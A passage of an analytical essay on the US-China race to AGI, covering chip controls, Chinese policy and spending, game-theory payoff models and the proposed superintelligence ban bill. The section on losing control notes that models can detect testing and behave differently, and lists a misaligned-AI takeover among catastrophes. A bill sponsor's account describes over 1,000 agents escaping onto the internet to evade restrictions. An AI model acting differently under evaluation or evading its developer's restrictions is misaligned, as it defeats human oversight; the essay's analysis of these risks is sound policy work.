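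China appears to be working harder on chips. Brussels Report cites a December 2025 Reuters story about a Shenzhen laboratory that had built a prototype extreme ultraviolet lithography machine, the kind of equipment the United States has spent years trying to keep from China. Anthropic replies that China started its largest chip programs years before the controls. It also cites an analysis in which Huawei's output of computing power is only 4% of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2% in 2027.

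The early start shows that the controls did not create China's ambition, but they could still have strengthened it. Alexander, who supports the controls, writes that China sped up its chip development after they came in, and that the work will take a decade or more to pay off. If so, the controls probably hold China back now but will make it a stronger competitor later.

They may also make an agreement harder to reach. Toda Peace Institute's *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* objects that Amodei often compares AI to nuclear weapons but largely forgets the international institutions of the nuclear age, and treats universal participation as a distant hope. Anthropic supports talks with Chinese experts and thinks the talks will go best while America is far ahead. A large lead would give American negotiators more to offer and to threaten with. But China's government would have little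 reason to accept limits that kept it permanently in second place.

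## The case that the race is largely a story, tested against what China says and does

The advocates of speed and the advocates of a protected lead disagree about caution, but both plan for a China that is racing to build AGI or soon will be. Several people who study Chinese AI policy think this picture is mostly wrong, including Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who works on AI governance at the University of Cambridge. He writes in "The Most Dangerous Fiction" that a race "needs at least two competitors trying to win", and that the story of an American race with China for global dominance "began as, and in significant regards remains to date, a fiction" (quoted in Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025, *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*).

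He and other sceptics make three claims: AI competition has no finish line, treating it as a race can create a real one, and the race to AGI that already exists is mostly between American companies. Each claim could be true without the others. For example, China's leaders might badly want to reach AGI first even if doing so gave them no permanent advantage.

### Whether there is a finish line

In its Action Plan, the Trump administration promises to win the AI race "just like we won the space race". Arbel and Tokson reply that the space race had an obvious end, when astronauts planted a flag on the Moon, and that the AI race has none. Countries have long copied one another's weapons, and software is easier to copy than a battleship, so a country that gets ahead in AI will have to keep working to stay ahead. They argue that the only way to win for good would be to use a temporary lead to conquer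 China, destroy its ability to do AI research, or threaten it into permanent submission. They think officials who want this should admit it so the public can debate it.

Arbel and Tokson doubt that an AI able to improve itself would be a finish line, letting its owner pull away from everyone else. They expect diminishing returns, which are normal in technology, and they think hardware, factories and electricity would hold back even a very clever AI. China is strong in some of these. According to Chan, it added over 540 gigawatts of power capacity in 2025, and in four years it has built as much as the entire American grid.

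How long a lead lasts depends on how AI's abilities grow. Suppose China starts using self-improving AI six months after the United States and then follows the same path. If AI's abilities double every three months, American AI will always be four times as capable as Chinese AI. If they grow by the same amount each month, American AI will be twice as capable as Chinese AI a year after the Americans start, but only 11% more capable after five years. If each doubling takes less time than the last, the gap will keep widening.

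This arithmetic assumes that the leader does nothing with its lead. If the leader were four times as capable for a few months, it might be able to disable China's data centers, and China would then no longer be following the same path. Amadori and colleagues call the belief in such an outcome the "dominance doctrine". Ó hÉigeartaigh finds it "plausible" that AI will at some point let the leader keep its advantage indefinitely. Arbel and Tokson also concede that superintelligence could bring enormous strategic advantages, and they object to racing for it mainly because nobody yet knows how to control it. Their finish-line argument is therefore strong against a race for ordinary military or commercial AI but inconclusive against a race for superintelligence.

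Jacob Stokes of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, argues in *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) that a country with AGI would still have to turn it into wealth and power. The AI would have to do specific, valuable jobs more cheaply than the alternatives, which might be unworkable in some cases. This is a good reason to doubt that AGI would bring immediate dominance, though an AI far more capable than people might find ways around these obstacles.

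### How talk of a race could start one

Arbel and Tokson call the race a possible "hyperstition", a belief that makes itself true through the actions it inspires. It would be a security dilemma that starts with words. American officials would announce a race and spend more on AI, Chinese officials would respond in kind, and the Americans would then cite the Chinese spending as proof that the race was always real. Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging* describes essays in which a group of British experts similarly warns that the accuracy of the race framing matters less than its power to become self-fulfilling.

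The technology analyst Paul Triolo worries most about the idea that the first country to reach AGI will gain a decisive strategic advantage over the other. He argues in The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* (2025) that if both governments believe this, neither will let the other get there without some response. Nobody will know exactly how close each side is, so even a mistaken belief that the other side is ahead could be dangerous. He gives the example of Taiwan, where TSMC makes the most advanced AI chips. If China's government thought American companies were about to reach AGI with those chips, it might move against the island when it otherwise would not have.

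Chinese scholars make similar arguments. In *Beyond the AI Race*, Xiao, of Tsinghua University in Beijing, writes that talk of a race encourages each government to see the other's precautions as hostile. Xiao adds that AI failures can look like attacks. If an AI system malfunctions and disrupts another country's networks, officials there may have only minutes to decide whether it was deliberate, and they are more likely to assume the worst about a declared rival. Xiao asks both countries to "decouple the governance of risks from the competition over capabilities", without asking either to stop competing. China would gain if only the Americans followed this advice.

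Some evidence suggests that American talk of a race affects the Chinese debate. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, was at an AI conference in Shanghai when the Trump administration released its Action Plan in July 2025. She told Transformer that a Chinese participant had complained about the plan's first line, which declares a race for global dominance. The participant said the line made it very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. This is one person's account, but it describes the mechanism the sceptics have in mind.

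Computer chips provide stronger evidence. Chan told Congress that China's drive for self-sufficiency in semiconductors now resembles the Manhattan Project. He said American restrictions "kicked" the older Chinese chip programs "into high gear", beginning when the first Trump administration stopped TSMC from making Huawei's chips. Chinese companies supplied nearly 41% of China's AI chips in 2025, whereas Nvidia alone had supplied 90% or more before 2023. Some of that change occurred because Nvidia could not sell its best products there.

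This supports the idea of a security dilemma, but the cause was the restrictions, not talk of a race. Race talk could be true and still harmful. It creates a race only if China was not already in one, so the sceptics' case depends heavily on what China was trying to do beforehand.

### Who is racing to AGI

Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, answer that question in The Wire China's *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence* (2025). They write that most of China's influential policy advisers doubt that AGI is imminent and see today's methods as a promising step, but probably not enough to reach it. China's top leaders had not made AGI a national priority. They wanted AI to help the economy move beyond cheap exports, and in 2025 they passed a law promising private companies stronger rights, which suggests they weren't preparing for a state takeover of AI.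 Meanwhile, American companies were spending hundreds of billions of dollars to beat one another to AGI and citing China when they lobbied against regulation.

The American government has not raced consistently either. In 2024, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" for AGI. But the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan has called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong". Rendall and colleagues point out that a government determined to race would not keep loosening its chip controls. They add that neither country shows the secrecy of the nuclear arms race.

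In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, the historian Niall Ferguson (2026) describes two barely controlled races, one among a handful of companies and one between the two superpowers. In *How China Thinks About AI*, the journalist Derek Thompson (2026) says that people around the AI industry often admit to him that they are not experts on China just before defending America's strategy.

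### What the plans contain

China issued its AI+ initiative in August 2025. Transformer calls it the country's most comprehensive AI blueprint and found no mention of AGI or superintelligence in it. The initiative follows the pattern of Internet+, a 2015 program to bring the internet into every industry. Its most urgent aims are to boost the economy and cope with demographic problems. China's main economic planning agency has compared AI with the steam engine, electricity and the internet, which all spread through the economy without giving any country permanent control over the others.

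Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, finds this typical. He told Transformer that the Communist Party has long asked what a technology can do for its economic, political and social goals five years from now. He fears that American officials are working from an increasingly unrealistic picture of what China wants.

The 15th Five-Year Plan, which followed in March 2026, mentions general AI but commits China only to "explore development paths" for it. The plan uses more urgent language about foreign export controls, calling for "extraordinary measures" to overcome them, especially those on semiconductors.

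Even the line about general AI may refer to something more modest than Americans imagine. The Chinese term for AGI is *tongyong rengong zhineng*, which translates more directly as "general-purpose artificial intelligence". *Tongyong* is an everyday word for things that have many uses or fit many machines. So an official who wants general AI may mean one system that can work in a hospital, a factory and a tax office, rather than one that outperforms people at nearly everything.

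The same ambiguity weakens some of the evidence on the other side. Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* (2025) argues that AGI is a top priority in the Party's technology planning. It cites the 2017 national AI plan, which already included "data-driven general artificial intelligence mathematical models and theory", in Jamestown's translation. If *tongyong* meant "general-purpose" in 2017, that phrase shows only that China wanted versatile AI.

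China's support for research is harder to dismiss. In 2020, two years before ChatGPT, the Beijing city government and the national science ministry backed a new Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence. CSET's *China's Cognitive AI Research* examined Chinese scientific papers from 2018 to 2022. Most were about routine uses of AI, but a significant number dealt with technologies that might lead to AGI, and the study concluded that China's claims to be working toward AGI were genuine. However, a country can do such research for decades without trying to reach AGI first.

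*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) notes that China's leaders deliberate in private, so outsiders have to infer their intentions from public messages and rule changes. Spending and construction are useful checks on those inferences because they are expensive to fake.

### Money and compute

Chan told Congress that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together plan to spend $650 billion in 2026. Alibaba, one of China's largest AI companies, plans to invest more than $53 billion over three years, or about $18 billion a year. Microsoft alone spent about $80 billion in 2025. The gap is also wide among younger companies. Zhipu, a leading Chinese developer, has raised about $2 billion, including its stock market listing, while Microsoft has invested $13 billion in OpenAI.

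The Chinese state is also investing. Amadori and colleagues mention a government investment of 1 trillion yuan (about $138 billion) in AI and robotics. *A massive Chinese AI infrastructure push may lock Nvidia and AMD out* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes a larger plan from June 2026 for a $295 billion national network of data centers that would run mostly on Chinese chips. That is less than half of what the four American companies expect to spend this year alone.

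Transformer wrote in spring 2026 that the Chinese government had made no concerted move to centralize compute, which it called necessary for any serious state effort to build AGI. By September, *China Is Running a Different AI Race* (Osaji, 2026) had described several steps in that direction. The central government has taken control of where data centers are built, because local governments were building them without checking demand or electricity supply. It is also building a National Unified Computing Power Network, which lets companies use spare capacity in data centers elsewhere. A program from 2022 sends the heaviest computing work to western provinces, where energy is easier to get.

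China is pooling compute mainly to make it cheap for many companies. A drive for AGI would instead concentrate chips among a few developers. Scattered data centers are also poorly suited to training one enormous model, because the chips have to exchange data constantly. Still, a government that already decides where data centers go and can direct work among them could reserve them for a single project faster than a government starting from nothing.

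The pace of local construction is impressive but not extraordinary by American standards. The city of Beijing aims to add 50,000 petaflops of AI computing power in the second half of 2026, according to *China, long seen as the world's factory* (Deng, 2026). That is about equal to 50,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which date from 2022 and each perform about one petaflop, or a quadrillion calculations a second. Chan says American companies are deploying hundreds of thousands of AI chips.

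These comparisons are better evidence of China's capabilities than of its intentions. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told Transformer that it would make no sense for Chinese developers to bet everything on scale, because they have fewer advanced chips and less capital. Spreading AI through the economy suits a country with strong industry, plenty of specialized data and many mid-level engineers. If scarcity is the main reason for China's strategy, that could change once China makes enough chips of its own. The semiconductor program would then matter for AGI as well, whatever its planners intend today.

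China may also want to reach AGI by a route that needs fewer chips. *China's Embodied AI* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2025) documents state support for "embodied AI", meaning AI in robots, drones and other machines that act in the physical world, and finds that China is pursuing it both for profit and as a path to AGI. Zhu Songchun, who leads the Beijing institute, doubts that ever larger language models will lead to AGI. He and Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, think a true AGI must be able to interact with the physical world. Americans who count only chips could underestimate this effort. But robots are worth building even if they never lead to AGI, particularly for a country with China's factories, so spending on them is weak evidence of a race.

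### What the founders want

The chief executives of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI. Eddie Wu of Alibaba has called it the company's primary objective, and Amadori and colleagues list Alibaba with Meta among the established companies aiming for superintelligence. Chinese companies are also talking more about self-improving AI. *Trump on superintelligence*, by the blogger jacquesthibs (2026), reports that Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist has called recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". Chinese companies seem to the blogger to take AGI seriously now but not yet to think much about superintelligence.

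This is the weakest part of the sceptics' case. OpenAI pursued AGI without a government order, and Zhipu can do the same. When Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke wrote in The Wire China that China was not racing, they were mainly describing the government and its advisers, and their evidence is now more than a year old.

They could answer that the founders' stated ambitions prove little when Chinese companies are investing only a fraction of what their American rivals spend. Chan, who does not call the race a fiction, agrees that the industry as a whole cares more about efficiency, adoption and robots than about AGI. Graham Webster of Stanford University told Transformer that Americans tell a heroic story in which one laboratory reaches AGI and opens a new era for humanity, and that he finds little of this in China. But a company could build a dangerous model without believing that story. The founders'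 statements and their companies' spending suggest that Chinese companies are in the race to AGI, but with far fewer resources than the leaders.

The race for customers is much less in doubt. American Affairs calls China's desire for international AI leadership "beyond dispute" and criticizes Americans for judging the race by measures they favor, such as benchmarks, data centers and the date of AGI. China became a peer of the United States by selling good enough products at very low prices, and it could do so again. Osaji likewise thinks China's leaders expect the dominant AI power to be the country whose systems the world uses, which may not be the country with the strongest model. If so, China is racing hard, but not mainly to reach AGI first.

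### Signs that Beijing is taking AGI more seriously

China's military and security agencies have long wanted AI for both defense and attack, as Chan told Congress. Triolo wrote in 2025 that the companies building China's most advanced models were all civilian, with little or no connection to the armed forces. Both statements can be true, because an army can download an open-weight model and adapt it without contacting the developer. Military demand gives the state a reason to want strong AI, but most military uses, such as guiding drones or sorting intelligence, do not require AGI.

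Some people who consider Chinese AI a serious threat still dislike the idea of a race. CNAS's *Sharper* (2026) summarizes a report by Daniel Remler, who argues that advanced Chinese systems endanger American security no matter how far ahead the United States is. He wants officials to measure that danger directly instead of asking who is winning.

Beijing has also begun to guard its AI industry more closely. According to reports that Amadori and colleagues cite, by 2025 it had warned AI leaders not to travel to the United States, for fear that they might reveal secrets or be used as bargaining chips. The export controls it proposed in October 2026 would protect the technology too. These steps show that China considers AI strategic, but not that it is aiming for AGI, because governments protect many industries that they are not racing to perfect.

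In mid-November, *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theoretical journal, published an article about an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself. It warned that such an AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet, jacquesthibs reports. The article did not call for a slowdown, and some readers think the journal was expressing its own view rather than announcing a policy. The prospect of an intelligence explosion can frighten a government into caution or tempt it to reach it first, and it has done both in the United States.

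Stokes's *Superpowers and AGI* gives perhaps the most balanced judgment. It considers four ways of interpreting Chinese policy and finds some truth in each. It concludes that AGI is becoming a higher priority for the Chinese government, but is not the "North Star" for Chinese AI that it is in Silicon Valley, and might never be. His CNAS report advises Washington to pursue diplomatic channels with China, but also to run an exercise testing how the United States might stop China from developing AGI, and to prepare to steal the technology if China gets it first. These may be sensible precautions, but they would also give a Chinese official who read them a new reason to hurry.

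### How to recognize a state-led drive

So far there is no good public evidence that China's government has begun a drive to reach AGI first. If it did, it would need chips, electricity and skilled people that China now uses for other things, and moving them would leave traces. The most telling signs would be these:

- The government takes chips from ordinary business use and gives hundreds of thousands of them to one or two developers.
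- The central budget pays for training the largest models, at tens of billions of dollars a year, while programs to spread AI through the economy have to wait.
- Leading researchers from competing companies move to a single organization and stop publishing.
- All the top developers stop releasing their weights at about the same time, on official orders.
- A national plan sets a deadline for AI that outperforms people, in words that could not simply mean general-purpose software.

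Most of these signs have innocent explanations on their own. A company might stop releasing weights because it needs the money, and researchers might stop publishing to protect trade secrets. The first sign would be the hardest to explain away, because chips are scarce in China and losing them would hurt businesses. If several signs appeared within a few months, a drive for AGI would be the most likely explanation.

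The Chinese government could try to hide such a project, but a data center with hundreds of thousands of chips uses as much electricity as a city and is visible from space. Stokes recommends that the United States develop better ways to track the chips and other inputs that AGI would require. If that worked, American officials would not have to assume the worst. They could accept delays for safety now and reconsider if they saw signs of such a project. They would get more warning if China built a new data center of that size, which takes a year or more, than if it reserved existing ones, which the government could do with a single order.

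## The case that racing is worse than losing

A small group of philosophers and policy researchers would want the United States to stay out of a race to AGI even if several of those signs appeared and China really was trying to build it first. Most advocates of speed would consider that enough reason to race. The group accepts much of what these advocates believe about AI, but thinks those beliefs count against racing.

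Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the case for racing assumes that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this. If both assumptions are true, they say, a race could easily start a war, produce an AI that nobody can control, or end democracy in the country that wins. If either is false, there is much less reason to race.

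Rendall and colleagues add the risk of being overtaken to those of war and lost control. These writers' arguments give even a government that puts its own citizens first a reason to avoid a race, because a nuclear war or an uncontrolled AI would kill Americans along with everyone else. But they mostly do not say that the United States should prefer to lose a race it cannot prevent.

### Being overtaken

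At most one country can win a race to superintelligence, and the country that starts it may not win. The United States would begin as the favorite, but if its push provoked China into an all-out effort, the United States would face a stronger competitor than before.

The winner would also need a large enough lead to dominate its rival. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum picture AI progress as a series of numbered levels. A country at level 30 might dominate one at level 15 but might have no decisive advantage over one at level 29. To build a 15-level lead, the leading country would have to stop its rival from stealing its models. In 2025 they wrote that AI companies' computer security was generally thought to be at level two or three on a separate five-level scale, where only level five would keep out a determined, well-funded state.

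### Provoking a war

Katzke and Futerman argue that the race will gain the United States little if Chinese spies can steal American models, because China will keep up. If good security prevents the theft, they argue, China may attack the American project before it is finished.

Nuclear powers avoid attacking one another because each could still retaliate after a first strike. A superintelligence would be decisive only if it could take that ability away, perhaps by finding hidden submarines or building an impenetrable missile defense. A government that expected to lose its nuclear deterrent would have a strong reason to act while it still had one. It might attack data centers with computer viruses or conventional missiles and hope to keep the war small.

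Katzke and Futerman see only three ways for a racing country to escape this danger, and none helps much. China might not realize how important superintelligence is, but then it would not be racing either. The United States might hide its project, but it would have to hide enormous data centers and the electricity they use. Or China might hold off because it expected to win, but then the race would be so close that neither side would have time for safety.

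Rendall and colleagues are less sure that a government would attack. Officials may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction or doubt that they could destroy a rival's AI program. A country also seems unlikely to risk nuclear war over what looks like ordinary computing, though the United States did risk nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis. The political scientist James Fearon, whom they cite, thinks countermeasures could protect nuclear weapons even from a superintelligence. But a government that wrongly feared losing those weapons could be quick to fire in a crisis.

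A race could lead to war even if no one attacked a data center. It would push armed forces to adopt AI faster, leaving people less time to think in a crisis. It might also tempt a weaker state to automate the launch of its nuclear weapons, for which the Soviet Union's "dead hand" system is a precedent. AI is also harder to count than missiles, so two countries could each believe they were likely to win a war.

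Caution would reduce only some of these dangers. It would give people more time to test military systems, but China might fear a careful American lead as much as a hasty one. The threat of a preventive attack therefore also counts against Amodei's plan for a protected lead. Rendall and colleagues make the same criticism of Aschenbrenner, writing that he seemed to assume the United States could reach superintelligence without China going to war, and then either intimidate China's government or overthrow it with acceptable losses.

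### Losing control

Developers train an AI by rewarding it for what it does, and they usually can't see why it does it. Many different goals can produce the same good behavior in training and then lead to different behavior afterwards. Recent models can often detect when someone is testing them, and sometimes act differently as a result. In a 2023 survey that Rendall and colleagues cite, 40% of AI researchers saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043.

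A race leaves less time to solve this problem. If AI advances twice as fast, safety researchers have half as long to work with each generation of models before the next one replaces it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that much safety research consists of testing whether a model is dangerous. The results are of little use if competition keeps the developer from stopping when a model proves dangerous.

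Advocates of speed reply that safety researchers need powerful models to study, and that those models can help with the research. Both points are true and justify building each generation of models, but they don't justify rushing to the next one. A developer that waited six months could use that time to study its best model's flaws with the model's own help.

A country could pull far ahead only if AI improved extremely fast, which would also leave its developers the least time to check each version. So winning is worth most when the winner is most likely to lose control. I think this is the strongest part of the Manhattan Trap, because it doesn't depend on guessing what China's government would do.

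Even a superintelligence that obeyed its owners could harm the country that built it. The few people in charge of it would have the same advantage over other Americans that the United States would have over China. Elections and courts might not restrain an American winner, as defenders of speed expect them to, because an AI that could replace a dictator's police and soldiers could also replace a democracy's. This makes winning less valuable than it looks, though it does not show that an American victory would be as bad as a Chinese one.

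Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list five possible catastrophes, each of which could kill at least 100 million people or do comparable harm:

- an AI with the wrong goals takes over;
- people use an obedient AI to seize power or do great harm;
- a country starts a war to stop its rival from getting AGI;
- many smaller disruptions add up until society collapses;
- people gradually hand so much power to AI systems that they cannot take it back.

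Alignment research by itself prevents only catastrophes caused by an AI with the wrong goals. Several other kinds could happen years after the first AGI, so a country could win the race and still suffer one.

### A trust dilemma

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think the prisoner's dilemma used to argue for racing understates the danger and overstates the winner's gain. They lower the payoff from 2 to 1 for each country when both race, and from 4 to 3 for a country that races alone. If China holds back, the United States then gets 3 whether or not it races.

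Katzke and Futerman go further and call the situation a trust dilemma. Here are their payoffs with the two countries filled in, the American payoff first:

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **United States holds back** | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| **United States races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Each country now does best by doing whatever the other does, and both would rather hold back together than race. With these numbers, the United States should hold back if it thinks the chance that China will too is more than one in nine. If holding back together were worth only 3 to each country, that chance would have to be more than one in two.

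The table shows that a government can want to win and still do better by holding back. It doesn't prove that the two countries are in a trust dilemma. Someone who thinks the United States could win safely and gain enormously from it will give racing alone the highest payoff, which makes the game a prisoner's dilemma again. Whether the two governments could ever trust each other enough to hold back is a separate question.

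### How a race wears down safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses a mathematical model to explain why competitors skimp on safety. Several teams try to build the first powerful AI. The model assigns each team a random level of capability between 0 and a maximum, µ. Each team then chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

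A team scores 1 if its own AI works, 1 − e if another team's AI works, and 0 if anyone's AI causes a disaster, where e is the team's enmity towards its rivals. A team with an enmity of 0 does not care who wins, while one with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

In the simplest case, no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. Suppose a team lowers its safety by 0.01. Its chance of winning rises by 0.01/µ, and winning is worth s × e more to it than losing to a rival whose AI works. But it also adds an extra 1% risk of disaster whenever it would have won anyway, which is one time in n with n teams. The team keeps cutting safety until the gain no longer exceeds the loss, which happens at s = µ/(e × n). If that formula gives more than 1, the team chooses complete safety.

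With two teams, an enmity of 1 and µ = 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5, and half of all races end in disaster. Adding teams raises the risk, because each team is less likely to win and so less likely to suffer from its own carelessness. Lower enmity reduces the risk because teams have less to gain by winning. A higher µ also reduces it, because differences in capability matter more and teams gain less by skipping precautions.

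The formulas give these risks of disaster:

| | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1, µ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5, µ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 1, µ = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, enmity 1, µ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

In the model, the race becomes more dangerous when teams know more about their own and each other's capabilities. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to take more risks. If every team knows every team's capability, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by its enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With an enmity of 1 and a lead of 0.2, it chooses a safety level of 0.2. This partly supports Amodei's plan, because a larger lead makes the leader more careful.

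Nobody knows the real value of µ, so the percentages are not forecasts. The model also leaves out war, which may change its finding about information. Secrecy could make developers less desperate to stay ahead, but could also lead two governments to misjudge each other's strength. The findings about enmity and the number of teams are more useful. They suggest the United States could make a race safer by having fewer companies compete at the frontier, even if China changed nothing.

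### When racing pays

A race could be dangerous and still be worth running if it made victory much more likely. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the United States would win 80% of the time if it raced and 60% if it was cautious. Caution carries a 5% risk of catastrophe, whoever wins. An American win without a catastrophe is worth 1, a Chinese win without one is worth v (1 − e in the model above), and a catastrophe is worth 0.

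Caution is then worth 0.95 × (0.6 + 0.4v). If racing carries a risk r, it is worth (1 − r) × (0.8 + 0.2v). Setting the two equal gives the highest risk at which racing still pays:

| Value of a safe Chinese victory (v) | Racing pays only if its catastrophe risk is below |
|---|---|
| 0 | 29% |
| 0.5 | 16% |
| 0.9 | 7% |

So two people who agree on every fact about AI could still disagree about racing, because they differ on how bad a Chinese victory would be. Someone who thinks it would be as bad as a catastrophe should accept almost a 29% risk of catastrophe to prevent it. Someone who thinks it would be nearly as good as an American victory should accept a risk only about two percentage points higher than the risk under caution.

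Katzke and Futerman recall that the physicist Arthur Compton, discussing whether the first atomic test might burn up the atmosphere, said it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk ending humanity. Others would reply that an AI dictatorship might never end. That is a good reason to choose a low v if a Chinese victory would mean permanent rule over everyone, but not if China would just sell more software and have a stronger navy.

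The calculation also assumes that racing raises the American chance of winning by 20 percentage points. If China raced in response and the chance stayed at 60%, racing would be justified only if it were no riskier than caution. The catastrophe figure should also include any added risk of nuclear war.

Defenders of speed can reply that haste may add very little risk. If racing raised the risk from 5% to 6%, it would be the better choice in all three rows of the table. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers' median estimates of the risk of human extinction are often around 5%, and that 38% to 51% of researchers see at least a 10% chance of an outcome that bad. But surveys like these can't settle the choice, because they estimate the total danger from AI and not how much of it comes from haste.

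### If China races anyway

The most serious objection is that China may race whatever the United States does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what a country should do if it is certain its rival will race. They answer that no rival is certain to race, and that American restraint would make China less likely to do so. But if China does race, the United States still does slightly better by racing too, both in their revised payoffs and in Katzke and Futerman's.

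Katzke and Futerman also describe a case in which a government would build superintelligence. American officials see a 10% chance of losing control of it if they build it and a 20% chance that China will build it if they don't. They consider Chinese dominance as bad as extinction, so they build it. The answer changes if dominance is only a third as bad as extinction and China's project also has a 10% chance of escaping control. Holding back then carries a 2% risk of extinction and an 18% risk of dominance, which together are as bad as an 8% risk of extinction. That is lower than the 10% risk from building, so the officials should wait.

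China might also be less careful than the United States. The break-even calculation can allow for this by giving a Chinese victory its own risk of catastrophe, which American haste does not affect. If that risk is 5% and v is 0.5, racing is worthwhile as long as the American project's risk is below about 17%. If the Chinese risk is 20%, the limit rises to about 19%. With v at 0.9, the same increase in Chinese risk raises the limit from 7% to 11%. A careless rival is a reason to accept more risk, especially for people who would not otherwise mind losing, but it doesn't justify unlimited haste.

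Rendall and colleagues suggest making a careless rival safer by giving it the results of safety research, since no government wants its rival to lose control of a superintelligence. The United States did something similar during the Cold War when it told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, locks that help prevent unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. Sharing research would help if Chinese developers did not know how to make their AI safe, but it would help less if they knew how and skipped the work to save time.

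Roussel and colleagues find that a country can do best by holding back even when its rival races. In their model, each country either races or pauses, and a country that wins by racing has a 15% risk of causing a catastrophe. A country that pauses can still win, so "pausing" means developing AI slowly with every precaution. Two of the researchers work at the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence.

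The result depends on how much worse a catastrophe would be than losing, compared with how much better winning would be. Suppose two evenly matched countries expect the winner to take everything and are fairly sure what it takes to build superintelligence. The formulas then give these results:

- If the gap between losing and catastrophe is less than about 1.6 times the gap between winning and losing, both countries race.
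- If it is between 1.6 and 8.9 times, each pauses if it expects the other to.
- If it is more than 8.9 times, each pauses even if the other races.

A country that is far ahead has more reason to pause. Suppose the leader would win 90% of the time if both countries did the same thing. Once the ratio is about 1, the leader does best to pause whatever its rival does, even though its chance of winning falls to 67% if the rival races. The rival keeps racing until the ratio reaches about 3.7. So a leader can reasonably be careful while its rival hurries. But in the model, pausing removes all risk from a country's own AI, so it looks better than it probably is.

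### A bill to ban superintelligence

In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would turn a strong version of this view into policy. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) calls Sanders the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban. The bill, which Congress has not passed, would forbid anyone to develop or deploy superintelligence and pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reports that several employees of leading AI companies have endorsed the bill.

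The sponsors of a proposed ban on artificial superintelligence argue that developers are already losing control. In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, Bernie Sanders's Senate office describes an incident in which more than 1,000 AI agents at OpenAI got onto the internet on their own and worked together to get around the company's restrictions, which OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice.

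Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* defines superintelligence very broadly, as any AI that matches people "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. That would cover AGI as well as AI far more capable than people. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026) objects that AI already in use has the traits the bill would ban. The sponsors have a reason to draw the line early, since a ban that began only after someone had built a superintelligence might come too late, but this could also ban useful systems that pose little danger.

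The bill would bind American developers immediately, while the government would still have to seek agreements with other countries. Roussel and colleagues quote the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, which opposed an earlier proposal on the grounds that a one-sided moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China". Some AI executives would slow down only if others did. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, would support a pause if he knew that other countries and companies were pausing too, according to *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from Bernie Sanders's Senate office.

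A permanent ban is much riskier than the caution in the break-even calculation, where the careful country still won 60% of the time. A country that never builds superintelligence cannot win a race to it, so the ban would succeed only if nobody else built it either. The bill tells the government to use diplomacy and export controls to stop others from building it. Rendall and colleagues doubt that restrictions could work forever, even with an international agreement, because better methods will probably eventually let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware.

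## How large the American lead is and how quickly it leaks

The further ahead of China the United States is, the more time it can spend on caution without losing its lead. Estimates of that lead made in 2026 range from about six weeks to about eight months, mainly because they use different tests.

The research organization Epoch AI combines results from dozens of benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) runs its own tests. The Chinese company Moonshot AI announced its model Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026, and neither organization has published an estimate of how many months the model is behind the US frontier. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) estimated K3's lag on Epoch's index and on a popular index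 from the testing firm Artificial Analysis.

| Chinese models | Measure | Months behind |
|---|---|---|
| Best models, 2023 to 2025 | Epoch AI's index | 7 on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | CAISI's tests | about 8 |
| Kimi K3, July 2026 | Epoch AI's index, estimated by scaling01 | 4.4 to 5.3 |
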